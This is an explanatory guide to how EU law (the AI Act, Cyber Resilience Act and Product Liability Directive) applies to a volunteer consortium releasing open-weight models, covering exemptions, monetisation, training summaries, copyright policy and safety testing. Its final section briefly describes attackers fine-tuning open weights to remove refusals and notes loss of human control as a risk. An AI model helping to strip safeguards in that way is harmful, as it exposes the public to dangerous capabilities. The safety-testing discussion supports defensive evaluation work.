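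Under the AI Act, some free releases must count as commercial even if they earn nothing, most obviously those of companies that publish models as part of their business. Some open projects would like to argue that a free release that earns nothing is never commercial, which is roughly the rule for open-source software in EU cybersecurity law. But if the AI Act had that rule, nobody who met the conditions for the exemption would be a provider, and the two duties that the exemption leaves in place, the copyright policy and the training summary, would apply to almost no one.

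The consortium would do best to assume that it is a provider. For the small model, it would then have to prepare only those two documents. If it wrongly assumed that it was not a provider, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What counts as monetisation

Recital 103 of the AI Act withholds the open-source exemption from models that someone provides "against a price" or otherwise monetises. It also states that offering a model through an open repository is not in itself monetisation, so the upload that may make the foundation a provider doesn't cost it the exemption. The European Commission illustrates the test with examples on both sides:

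| Arrangement | Does it end the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Academic use is free, but commercial use or use above a certain scale costs money | Yes |
| Users pay for support or services without which the model would not work or be accessible | Yes |
| Users have to buy support, training or maintenance to get access | Yes |
| The model is available only on the provider's own site, which charges a fee or shows paid advertisements | Yes |
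| Users have to let the provider process their personal data | Yes, unless this serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain |
| The provider sells optional services that do not affect free use | No |
| The provider sells a premium version, extensions or plug-ins alongside a free model | No |
| One microenterprise sells to another | No |

In most of these examples, the answer depends on whether a user can get the model and run it without giving the provider anything. For example, if the cloud company trained a model and offered it only through a free chat page with advertisements, it would be monetising the model. The page would probably not count as monetisation if the company also put the weights on Hugging Face, because the Commission's example covers only models that the provider hosts exclusively.

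A *microenterprise* has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A developer that sells its model keeps the exemption only if both it and the buyer are microenterprises. A nine-person start-up could therefore sell to another microenterprise, but would lose the exemption by selling to the hospital group. The Commission doesn't explain whether it would lose the exemption altogether or only for that customer.

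Dual licensing is harder to classify than the table suggests. Open-source companies often publish a program under copyleft terms and sell a second licence to customers who don't want to share their own changes. Commercial users can still use the program for free, whereas in the Commission's example they have to pay. The copyleft release should therefore qualify, but the Commission uses "dual licensing" without distinguishing the two kinds.

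Charging for security fixes is also risky. The Commission allows a provider to sell "update systems", but it counts paid services tied to the model's security as monetisation if the model would not work or be accessible without them. If the foundation found that a certain prompt made the small model reveal personal data, and gave the corrected weights only to subscribers, it could argue that this was not monetisation, since the faulty model would still run. But it would do better to publish the fix to everyone.

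The Commission's test is more lenient than the recital it is based on. Recital 103 lists technical support and other services related to a component as ways of monetising it, without specifying that users must be obliged to buy them. The Commission's narrower reading makes sense because optional support funds much open-source work. A court could still prefer the recital's wording, which is a risk for any project that depends on support contracts.

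### The exemption for open-source AI systems

Under Article 2(12), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems released under a free and open-source licence. Models have a separate exemption, so the foundation can't use this one to avoid its duties for the small model. Article 2(12) would matter if the foundation also published a complete chat program built on the model.

The Act still applies in three cases: if the system is high-risk, engages in a banned practice, or falls under the transparency rules in Article 50. Those rules require providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*.

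The foundation's chat program talks to people and generates text, so it falls under Article 50 even if it is free and fully open. The start-up would have to meet the high-risk rules, once they apply, even if it published its recruitment tool under Apache 2.0. The exemption in Article 2(12) still covers systems such as a program that sorts a library's old catalogue cards, but these have very few obligations under the Act anyway, so the exemption helps a language model project much less than it appears to.

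It is also unclear whether a paid system can qualify for the exclusion in Article 2(12). The article mentions only the licence, and a program under an open licence can still be sold. Under Recital 103, monetised "AI components" do not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. That term covers models, tools and data, but does not obviously include a whole system. The Commission's guidelines cover only models.

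### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. Like the AI Act, it covers only commercial supply, but its recitals explain in much more detail when supplying open-source software counts as commercial.

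Supplying software is commercial if the maker charges for it, uses free software as a platform for selling other services, or requires personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Open-source software that its maker does not monetise is not commercial, however regularly the maker releases it and whoever paid for the development. A non-profit organisation can earn money without its open-source software becoming commercial, provided it spends everything it earns after costs on its non-profit aims.

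The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), published in draft in March, gives the example of a non-profit that gives away an open-source browser and earns money from deals with search engines. Because the earnings serve its non-profit aims, the browser is not on the market in the legal sense. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for non-profits. If the foundation charged users for access to the small model and spent all the revenue on research, it would still lose the AI Act's exemption.

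The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance treats a paid version and a nearly identical free "community" version as separate products, so a company can be the manufacturer of the one it sells without being the manufacturer of the one it gives away. Under the final guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if donors give more than the software costs, but donations that work as an access fee do. In an example from the draft guidance, a publisher shares its source code with everybody but reserves ready-to-run copies and guaranteed security fixes for donors, which amounts to charging a price.

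The regulation places lighter obligations on organisations that sustain open-source software without selling it. An *open-source software steward* is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. Its reporting duties depend on its role. Under the draft guidance, a foundation that only manages a project's brand and collects donations does not have to report anything. One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents, and one that also employs engineers on the software must report exploited vulnerabilities too. According to the European Commission's website, stewards do not face administrative fines.

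The consortium's foundation would probably be the steward of its training code and chat program if other companies build on them. The 300 volunteers acting without a foundation could not be stewards, because a steward has to be a legal person.

These rules do not clearly cover the weights. The regulation defines software as a part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code", and the Commission explains code as instructions for a computer. Weights are numbers that a program reads. The regulation also covers only products meant, or reasonably likely, to have a data connection to a device or network, and a file of weights has none by itself. Article 12 explains how high-risk AI systems can meet both the regulation's own requirements and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so the drafters plainly expected some AI systems to be covered products. The foundation's chat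 program may therefore be covered, and the weights may be covered as part of it.

Even if the weights did count as software on their own, they might not qualify as open-source software under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's definition requires public source code, and nobody has settled what the source code of a model is. If it includes the training code, a company that published only weights could not rely on the lenient rules for open-source software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists a broader definition of open-source software among the changes from the draft, though Orrick still describes public source code as a requirement. Orrick also reports that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the regulation fits with the AI Act.

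### The Product Liability Directive

The other laws mostly set out what a supplier has to do before and after release, while the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers who pays when a defective product injures someone. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but companies can't use the directive to recover their own losses.

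The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, putting such software on an open repository does not make it commercial, and supply by a non-profit is in principle not commercial either. Supply becomes commercial if the user pays for the software, or provides personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

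Suppose the start-up uses the small model in a paid health app, and the app tells a user to take ten times the right dose of a medicine. The start-up is liable as the app's manufacturer. If the foundation supplied the model outside a commercial activity, the user can't claim against it under the directive, and the start-up can't avoid liability by blaming the free component. If the supply was commercial, the foundation might be liable as well, and the "as is" clause in its licence would not protect it, because a manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. National negligence law applies separately in either case.

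It is uncertain here too whether weights are a product. Under recital 13, information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". The European Commission reads this broadly, stating in a footnote to its draft cybersecurity guidance that computer code itself is not a product. By the same reasoning, a file of weights could be considered information. But the directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable, and a component can be any item, tangible or intangible, that a manufacturer integrates into its product. Weights inside a health app fit that description well. Courts will therefore probably treat a company that sells weights to app makers as a component manufacturer, even if they might hold that the file alone is not a product.

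### Six arrangements for the consortium

Suppose the foundation publishes the small model together with its chat program, so that each law has something to apply to. The table shows whether each rule would probably treat an arrangement as commercial. In the AI Act columns, "yes" means that the supplier loses the exemption. In the other two columns, it means that the law covers the supplier as a manufacturer.

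| Arrangement | AI Act, exemption for models | AI Act, exemption for systems | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free download | No, users give nothing | No, the licence is open | No, the foundation does not monetise it | Probably not, because the foundation is a non-profit |
| Donations | No, if they are voluntary | No | No, unless they work as an access fee | Probably not, unless they work as a price |
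| Donated compute | No, users give nothing | No | No, the source of funding is irrelevant | Probably not, since users pay no price |
| Paid support from the foundation | Only if users need it to get or run the model | Unclear, because Article 2(12) does not mention payment | No, if the foundation sells it separately | Probably not, if it is optional |
| Cloud company's paid hosting | Not for the foundation, whose free download remains | Yes, for the company's service, which is not an open-source release | No, because customers only use the software remotely | Yes, for the company, since online software counts |
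| Paid licence for large firms | Yes, payment depends on scale | Yes, the licence is no longer open | Yes, and the non-profit rule covers only open-source software | Yes, the foundation charges a price |

A "no" in the model column means that the foundation, if it is a provider, keeps the exemption, though it may still have duties under the AI Act. Whether it is a provider depends on the business-related context, which the six arrangements affect to different degrees. Voluntary donations add little to that context. Donated compute is more of a problem, because the donor expects to sell hosting and the AI Act, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, has no rule that funding is irrelevant.

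In the hosting row, the foundation and the cloud company have separate responsibilities. Under Apache 2.0, the foundation can't stop others from selling access to the model. If another company's paid service ended the foundation's exemption, any permissively licensed model could lose its exemption the same way, so the relevant monetisation must be the provider's own. The cloud company's service may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which generally excludes software that people only use remotely. A separate directive on network security covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers.

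The paid licence is the only arrangement that counts as commercial under all four rules. It would probably bring the foundation little money, because few firms are large enough to owe the fee, and the foundation would lose all its exemptions at once.

### Free weights that sell the publisher's own hosting

The consortium's case is easier than most because a non-profit publishes the model and a company hosts it. It would be harder if the cloud company had trained the small model alone, published it under Apache 2.0 and sold access to it on its own servers. The company would then be giving the weights away so that programmers get used to the model and later pay someone, preferably the company, to run it.

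This release is almost certainly commercial under the AI Act because the company is publishing a product to win customers. The company is therefore a provider.

An open-weight model probably keeps the open-source exemption when its developer also sells hosting for it. Users can download the weights elsewhere without paying, so the hosting is an optional service of the kind the Commission allows. The opposing argument relies on recital 103, which mentions monetising through related services, "including through a software platform". Those words could describe paid hosting quite well. If a court took them literally, many companies that publish open weights would lose the exemption and have less reason to publish. The Commission's reading is better for openness, and its officials will apply it, but no court has confirmed it.

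The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to apply, because two examples in the draft guidance have different outcomes. In one, a publisher gives away a VPN app through which users can pay for additional servers. The Commission treats the free app as commercial because the publisher uses it to sell something else. In the other, a company publishes a free programming library that it also uses in its own paid product. The library is not commercial, and the company is only its steward.

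Plain weights, if the regulation covers them at all, are more like the library because users who download them aren't offered anything to buy. A free chat program with a button for switching to the company's paid servers is much more like the VPN app. The company could avoid the problem by leaving out the button or by letting users connect the program to any host they choose, though the Commission hasn't addressed the second design.

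The Product Liability Directive has no comparable examples. Its recitals mention a price and personal data as signs of commercial supply, and the free download involves neither. But they don't limit commercial supply to these signs, and a company that publishes software to attract customers is acting in a business context in the ordinary sense. National courts will have to decide, and they may disagree until a case reaches the EU's Court of Justice.

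The answer could also depend on size. A mixture-of-experts model might have 400 billion parameters and use 40 billion of them for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the exemption is available in principle. But the file is as big as the consortium's large model, so few users can run it themselves. The better view is that the exemption survives as long as other companies are also free to host the model, because users then have to pay for hardware but not for the publisher's permission. One could still argue that paid hosting is not really optional when the model is useless to most people without it. A provider that published the weights in a format that only its own servers could read would have a much weaker case for the exemption.

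The Commission lets a provider sell a better version of a model alongside the free one, but counts the two as a single model if they come from the same pre-training run. It is therefore also unclear whether the exemption covers the premium version or the provider must document that version separately. The provider should document the version it sells, because that version has no open licence and so doesn't meet the exemption's conditions by itself.

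A model's release date can also affect which liability law applies. Under the cybersecurity guidance, a maker places software on the market when it first offers it, and later downloads of the same version don't count as new placements. If courts apply the same idea to product liability, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in September 2026, would stay under the 1985 directive even for someone who downloads it in 2028, though lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. But the guidance applies only to the Cyber Resilience Act, and a court could decide that a developer that keeps updating a model has placed a new product on the market.

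## Publishing the training summary, copyright policy and other records

Providers that qualify for the open-source exemption must still produce a copyright policy and a training summary. The two documents overlap because the summary must describe how the provider treated website owners who objected to AI training. In the example consortium, the foundation must first find out what 300 volunteers collected and where they got it, which is harder than writing the documents.

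### What the copyright policy has to cover

Website owners can object to AI training in a form that software can read. The usual way is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) may not copy. The European Commission expects providers to have a policy of identifying and respecting such objections using state-of-the-art technology.

The Act doesn't say what else the policy should contain. The fullest guidance is the copyright chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2025. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, summarise its five measures. A company that signs the chapter agrees to:

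1. write a policy, keep it current and make somebody responsible for it
2. leave technical barriers against copying alone, and avoid websites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently
3. obey robots.txt and other machine-readable objections
4. reduce the risk that the model's output infringes copyright, and prohibit infringing uses
5. name a contact for rightsholders and handle their complaints within a reasonable time

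The second measure depends on a list of infringing websites that the Commission had not published as of January 2026, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues.

Under the fourth measure, a company puts the prohibition in its terms of use, while an open developer puts it in the model's documentation. This suits the foundation, because it could lose the exemption if it added a restriction to the licence. A company can also filter its model's output before the customer sees it, but a filter on a server doesn't apply to copies of the model that people download and run themselves. The foundation therefore has to keep the model from memorising protected text, which it can only do during training.

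### The training summary, part by part

Providers must write the summary on the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), a form with three sections. It is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it covers all the main sources without much technical detail. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Apertus 1.5 models, is a convenient example of a completed form:

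| Part of the form | What the provider states | Apertus 1.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Name and contact, EU representative, model versions, date on the market | Four models, 14 July 2026, no representative |
| Size and kind of data | A size band for each medium, latest collection date, languages | 17 trillion tokens of text, plus images and audio; collected up to 28 April 2026; more than 1,000 languages |
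| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, a general description of the rest | 18 datasets described one by one, with a link to the full list |
| Private datasets | Whether the provider licensed data or got it from other third parties | None |
| Crawled data | Whether the provider used crawlers, which ones, and on which sites | "Yes", without details |
| User data | Whether it trained on people's conversations or on data from its other services | None |
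| AI-generated data | Whether the provider generated training data, and with which models | Yes |
| Processing | How it respected objections and removed illegal content | A description of the filters |

The size bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. They apply to the size of the data after cleaning and before training, so repeated passes don't count. If the consortium trained its small model twice on the same 5 trillion tokens, it would report 5 trillion in the summary but use 10 trillion in its compute estimate.

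The institute left the representative line empty. Because Switzerland is outside the EU, the institute can do this only if Apertus qualifies for the open-source exemption, and the model's use policy makes that slightly uncertain.

Providers that continue training after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*.

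### How Apertus handled objections

Most web datasets derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt when it copies a page, but many site owners only began blocking AI crawlers in 2023, so the archive still holds their older pages.

The Apertus team identified websites that blocked at least one common AI crawler in January 2025 and removed them from its datasets, including pages copied as far back as 2013. It treated a block on OpenAI's crawler alone as an objection to AI training in general. The team also published its lists of blocked domains, which the OSAI Index links to, so owners can check whether their sites are on them.

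In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how honouring objections affects model performance. They applied the January 2025 objections to FineWeb-Edu, a large English web dataset, which removed 8% of its tokens. They then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on the filtered data and one on the original. Averaged over ten general tests, the filtered model scored 42.8% and the other 42.5%. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

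These results are weak evidence of what a larger model would lose from filtering, because both models had learned so little. They scored 32% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four answers per question, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered model did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues continued training a filtered model and added back different kinds of excluded pages. Medical pages made a noticeable difference, so their absence might matter to the hospital group that wants to fine-tune the consortium's small model.

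Filtering by website also misses copies on other sites. In the original data, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page. In the filtered data, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

For this reason, Apertus also uses a training method called the Goldfish loss, which skips about one token in 50 when teaching the model to predict text. The model never learns what comes next at those points, so it can't easily recite a long passage. *Apertus*, the technical report on the first models, finds that this prevented word-for-word recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times. The method also lets an open developer limit copying without a filter that users could switch off.

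The institute's summary of Apertus 1.5 has three weak points, which readers can find because it gives so much detail:

- The team reused its January 2025 list although it collected data until April 2026. If an owner first objected in October 2025, older copies of the site could still be in the training data.
- The team says it excludes share-alike data, but the summary gives the licence of one speech dataset, People's Speech, as a mixture of share-alike and plain attribution terms, without saying which part the team used.
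- The form says the provider used crawlers but doesn't name them.

The last omission lowered the summary's grades. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave the summary 2% for transparency about crawled data, and overall grades of C for transparency and C+ for usefulness. The summary of the first models had received A and A+. By December, the Lab's overview listed the new summary at B+ and A+.

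Swiss-ai also publishes a model card (the description page that accompanies a model) for Apertus, with a legal section on requests to remove personal data or copyrighted content. The training summary refers readers to that section and to a separate document on the Code of Practice for an outline of the copyright policy.

### When volunteers gathered the data

Apertus mostly started from well-known public datasets, which makes the form much easier to complete. The form treats a dataset as one ready-made collection, so 40 volunteers who each clean a part of FineWeb-2 add only one entry to the consortium's summary. They should record which version they used. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody can work out which pages they trained on.

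Data that volunteers copied themselves are harder to report. Suppose a volunteer contributes 200,000 Finnish news articles that she downloaded in 2023 with her own script. If she did this for the consortium, the foundation has used a crawler and must report its name and the sites it visited. If she did it years earlier as a hobby, the articles are probably a private dataset from a third party, which goes in a different part of the form. Publishers could not have blocked her script by name because they didn't know it existed, so the foundation should follow Apertus and treat a block on any AI crawler as an objection.

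The foundation can still check three years later whether website owners objected if each article has its web address. It could retrieve old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive, as Fan and colleagues did to trace when websites began blocking crawlers. If the volunteer kept only the text, nobody can check. The simplest rule is to reject web data that arrive without addresses and dates, even if this loses some good Finnish text.

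Volunteers would probably make mistakes if they filled in the official form themselves, because many would not know whether their data counted as public. The contributor form already has simpler questions, and one person at the foundation can sort the answers into the right parts of the official form. That person should also have the authority to exclude data, since the policy needs somebody responsible for it.

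If a publisher complains a week before training starts, the foundation can delete the articles in an afternoon. If the complaint comes after the model's release, the foundation can only leave the articles out of the next model's data.

### How many providers publish a summary

At first, hardly anyone did. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest releases in December 2025. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched the web, model repositories and company sites and found four: Apertus, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish project Bielik and Bria, an image model. Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab, which has continued the count:

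| Date | Summaries found | Models that the Lab thinks lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The December figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Together they suggest that nearly two-thirds of the models that need a summary have one. This is a rough estimate because some summaries cover a whole family of models, and others are for old models that don't need one until August 2027. The Lab may also have missed some, since providers put them in odd places. It found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act.

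To grade a summary, the evaluators answer up to 242 questions, such as whether it includes both the provider's name and contact details. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1 and is weighted by importance. Open projects lead the December ranking, with the best grades going to the French company Pleias, the first Apertus models and OpenLLM France's Luciole. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic get C or C+ for transparency and the same or lower grades for usefulness.

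However, developers that publish a model's weights don't always publish a good summary. Microsoft's Phi-4, which is available on Hugging Face, has the lowest grades of all. In response to a question on the form about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all laws on personal information. The Lab also lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Mistral's Devstral 2 among the models without a summary.

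A low grade doesn't prove a breach, because the Lab scores optional fields as if they were compulsory to reward providers who fill them in. It also sets the weights by its own judgement. The method favours models with simple data. A provider that truthfully answers "no" to a question about crawlers has nothing more to explain and gets full marks for that part. In the January assessment, one evaluator scored each summary and a colleague then checked the scores, which is less reliable than two people scoring separately.

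The Lab's complaints about content are more useful to the consortium than its grades. In August it found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form has a field for them, and that some had left out the names of their crawlers, which owners need in order to block them. Some providers wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether they did.

### How often Hugging Face projects mention the Act

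In *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), three researchers at the University of Passau looked for every mention of the AI Act on Hugging Face. They covered public models, datasets and demo applications created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched about 4.2 million repository cards (the description pages of models, datasets and applications), 1 million discussions and 73 million commits (saved changes to a project's files).

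A search for the Act's name, abbreviation and number produced 3,332 records. Two people independently read and sorted each one, agreeing in 96% of cases. More than half were irrelevant or not in English. The abbreviation "AIA" was the main cause, partly because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language. That left 1,394 cards (0.033%), 41 discussions and 132 commits.

| What the card contains | Cards |
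|---|---|
| A statement about compliance or responsibility | 1,129 |
| Material for learning about the Act | 137 |
| A tool for checking or supporting compliance | 116 |
| A claim that the Act does not apply | 9 |
| An alleged violation | 3 |

The statements are mostly a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners write that their model complies, and others tell users in the EU that compliance is the users' responsibility. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that owners say who is responsible but rarely explain how a model complies. Their examples fit this conclusion, but they didn't count how often owners give an explanation. Their largest category combines claims of compliance with claims about responsibility, and some of the statements introduce a longer section with supporting information.

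Of the nine owners who denied that the Act applied, one argued that it covers only models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The owner had mistaken the guidelines' rule of thumb for part of the Act.

The discussions are a poor substitute for enforcement. Fifteen of the 41 alleged a violation, but a single user opened ten of the fifteen, and other people reported that user as spam in three. Four of the other five were about licences and copyright. The Act had some effect on what people can download. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two well-known image models, said in one discussion that it was retiring them partly to prepare for the Act's requirements.

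It would be wrong to conclude from the 0.033% that nearly everyone on Hugging Face is breaking the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say themselves that silence doesn't prove a breach and that mentioning the Act doesn't prove compliance. The study also has several blind spots:

- It covers only English, so a French or Polish statement doesn't count.
- It leaves out gated repositories, such as the one for Apertus 1.5.
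- It searched cards, discussions and the descriptions of changes, so it could miss a summary in a separate file or on the developer's website.
- Most of the 3 million models are probably too small to be general-purpose, or are light fine-tunes whose makers are not providers.

The useful percentage would be the share of models with duties that also have the documents, and the Lab's much smaller count is closer to that. The study is better evidence that people who do write about the Act often have little idea what to write. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to provide templates and an automatic check that tells owners when they need compliance documents. Templates would help, but an automatic check would be difficult because a repository rarely shows how much compute the training took or whether the release was commercial.

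### Earlier audits of model and dataset cards

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also review earlier studies, most of which collected their data before the Act's model duties applied. They show how much information was missing anyway:

| Audit | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues (2024) | 32,111 model cards | Fewer than half of models had a card, and owners rarely filled in limitations or environmental impact |
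| Yang and colleagues (2024) | 7,433 dataset cards | 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, against 7.9% of those with no downloads |
| Longpre and colleagues (2024) | Datasets on Hugging Face and GitHub | More than 70% lacked a licence |
| Mamirov and colleagues (2025) | 100 model cards | Technical details were usually there, but safety information was mostly missing |
| Kapitsaki (2026) | 11,682 popular dataset cards | 3.47% described their source data |

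The share of models with a card has since risen to 66%, although the Passau study checked only that the file existed. Kapitsaki's figure is the most worrying for the consortium. If its volunteers build on popular datasets, the foundation usually won't be able to summarise where the data came from, because nobody recorded it. It would do better to choose the few datasets with good records, even if they are smaller.

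### Enforcement so far and whether to sign the Code

The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news service Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply with the summary duty. The Lab doesn't mention any fine or name a provider under investigation. Apparently 46 summaries are missing, several of them from the largest companies, and those providers are more obvious targets than a volunteer project that has published an imperfect form.

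Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories of the Code that hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories can still point to the Code when the office asks how they comply, whereas other providers have to explain why their own methods are adequate.

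Providers can sign individual chapters of the Code, as xAI did with the safety and security chapter. For the small model, only the copyright chapter would be of much use to the foundation, because the transparency chapter mainly covers documentation requirements that the open-source exemption removes. The Apertus team didn't sign the Code but published its own document based on it. The foundation could do the same, which would give it a ready-made checklist and let rightsholders see what it had promised, without 304 members having to agree on a formal commitment.

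The large model requires more paperwork because it doesn't qualify for the exemption. Under the Code's transparency chapter, the foundation would have to keep every version of its technical documentation for ten years after release and respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model. Ten years is a long time for a foundation that depends on donations, so it should deposit copies of the documentation with one of the universities.

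## Testing open models

The large model also needs safety tests, because the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to look for severe dangers and reduce them. Open weights let far more people do this testing. They also let people change the model after the tests, so the foundation has to test more than the version it publishes.

### What a download changes

If a company only sells access to its model, outsiders have to test it through the company's service. They see the answers but not the calculations behind them, and the company can close their accounts. Anyone who has the weights can run any test their hardware allows, inspect the calculations and publish the results without asking permission. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needs public weights for some of its safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are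 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Users can also retrain the models they download. Developers of open models have often reported how reliably the published version refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that a determined attacker may fine-tune the model before making such requests.

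Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training. Training the consortium's large model on another 300 million tokens would take 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP by the Commission's formula, or about 400 hours on one H100 chip, while the consortium's own run took about 27 million chip-hours. An attacker would need dozens of chips at once to hold the model, but only for a few hours. Since the foundation can't recall any copies, it has to find out before release what the most dangerous fine-tuned version could do.

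### The tools that testers share

Few projects write all their own test software. Many rely on Inspect or EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, open-source programs that give a model tasks, score its answers and record the results. UK AISI develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, and the program includes more than 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*. More than 240 people have contributed code to it, UK AISI reports, and Apollo Research, which tests models for safety, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, lists NVIDIA, BigScience and Nous Research among the harness's users in *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). The harness can also test checkpoints, which suits projects that publish them.

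Volunteers write much of the testing code. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a volunteer programme for Inspect Evals, a library of tests for Inspect. Volunteers worked in groups of five to ten, each with a manager, and had five weeks to turn published tests into working code. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for review, and pairs then checked each other's work. AISI paid for the library's upkeep, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Some contributors stay much longer. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* describes a grant-funded project that was planned for two months, took seven and led to 56 accepted changes.

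To check a new test, the maintainers run well-known models on it and expect scores within 5% of the published ones. Larger differences are fairly common, because the original researchers often don't publish their exact settings. Contributors who can't afford a full run use a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the questions. With a small sample, a correct copy of the test can fail the 5% check and a faulty one can pass. If a model's true score is 50%, for example, chance alone can move its result on 200 questions by about 7 points either way.

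EleutherAI's *Contributing to LM Evaluation Harness* requires contributors to run a publicly available model on a new test and compare the result with published scores. Open models are useful here because anyone can rerun the same weights years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model.

By May 2026, Inspect Evals had more than 120 tests, and its maintainers could no longer keep the quality up in a single package. New tests now stay in their authors' own repositories, and the library lists them with a link to an exact version, as Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains. Automatic checks confirm that the repository is public and that the version exists. An AI model, Claude, then checks whether the code matches its description and looks for threats such as stolen passwords or model-written programs running unprotected on the tester's computer. A maintainer can overrule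 Claude, according to Inspect Evals. Authors no longer have to show that their test gives the right scores, so a project that uses a listed test should check this itself.

The library has since become less open to outside contributors. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, states that only contributors the maintainers have approved in advance may submit changes. Everyone else can report a fault and upload the records of a test run that shows it.

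The AI Act has no category for testing tools. A program that sends a model questions and counts the correct answers is not itself a model, and it probably isn't an AI system either, since an AI system has to infer how to produce its output. A test that uses a model to grade answers is closer to being an AI system, but grading test answers is not a high-risk use. The Act's recitals list model testing among the services that suppliers provide to makers of high-risk systems, but the exemption for openly licensed tools protects the people who write Inspect or the harness, as well as the consortium's volunteers. An organisation such as Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains Inspect Evals, might count as a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act if companies rely on its software. If a faulty test leads the foundation to miss a danger, the foundation is still responsible for its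 model.

### What the AI Act and the Code require

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, which means trying to make it behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

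The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet these duties. It covers four risks in particular: loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, test their models against it, and report the results to the AI Office. The Commission lists OpenAI, Google and Mistral among the signatories, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The Act's duties still apply to any of these Chinese developers' models that have systemic risk and are on the EU market.

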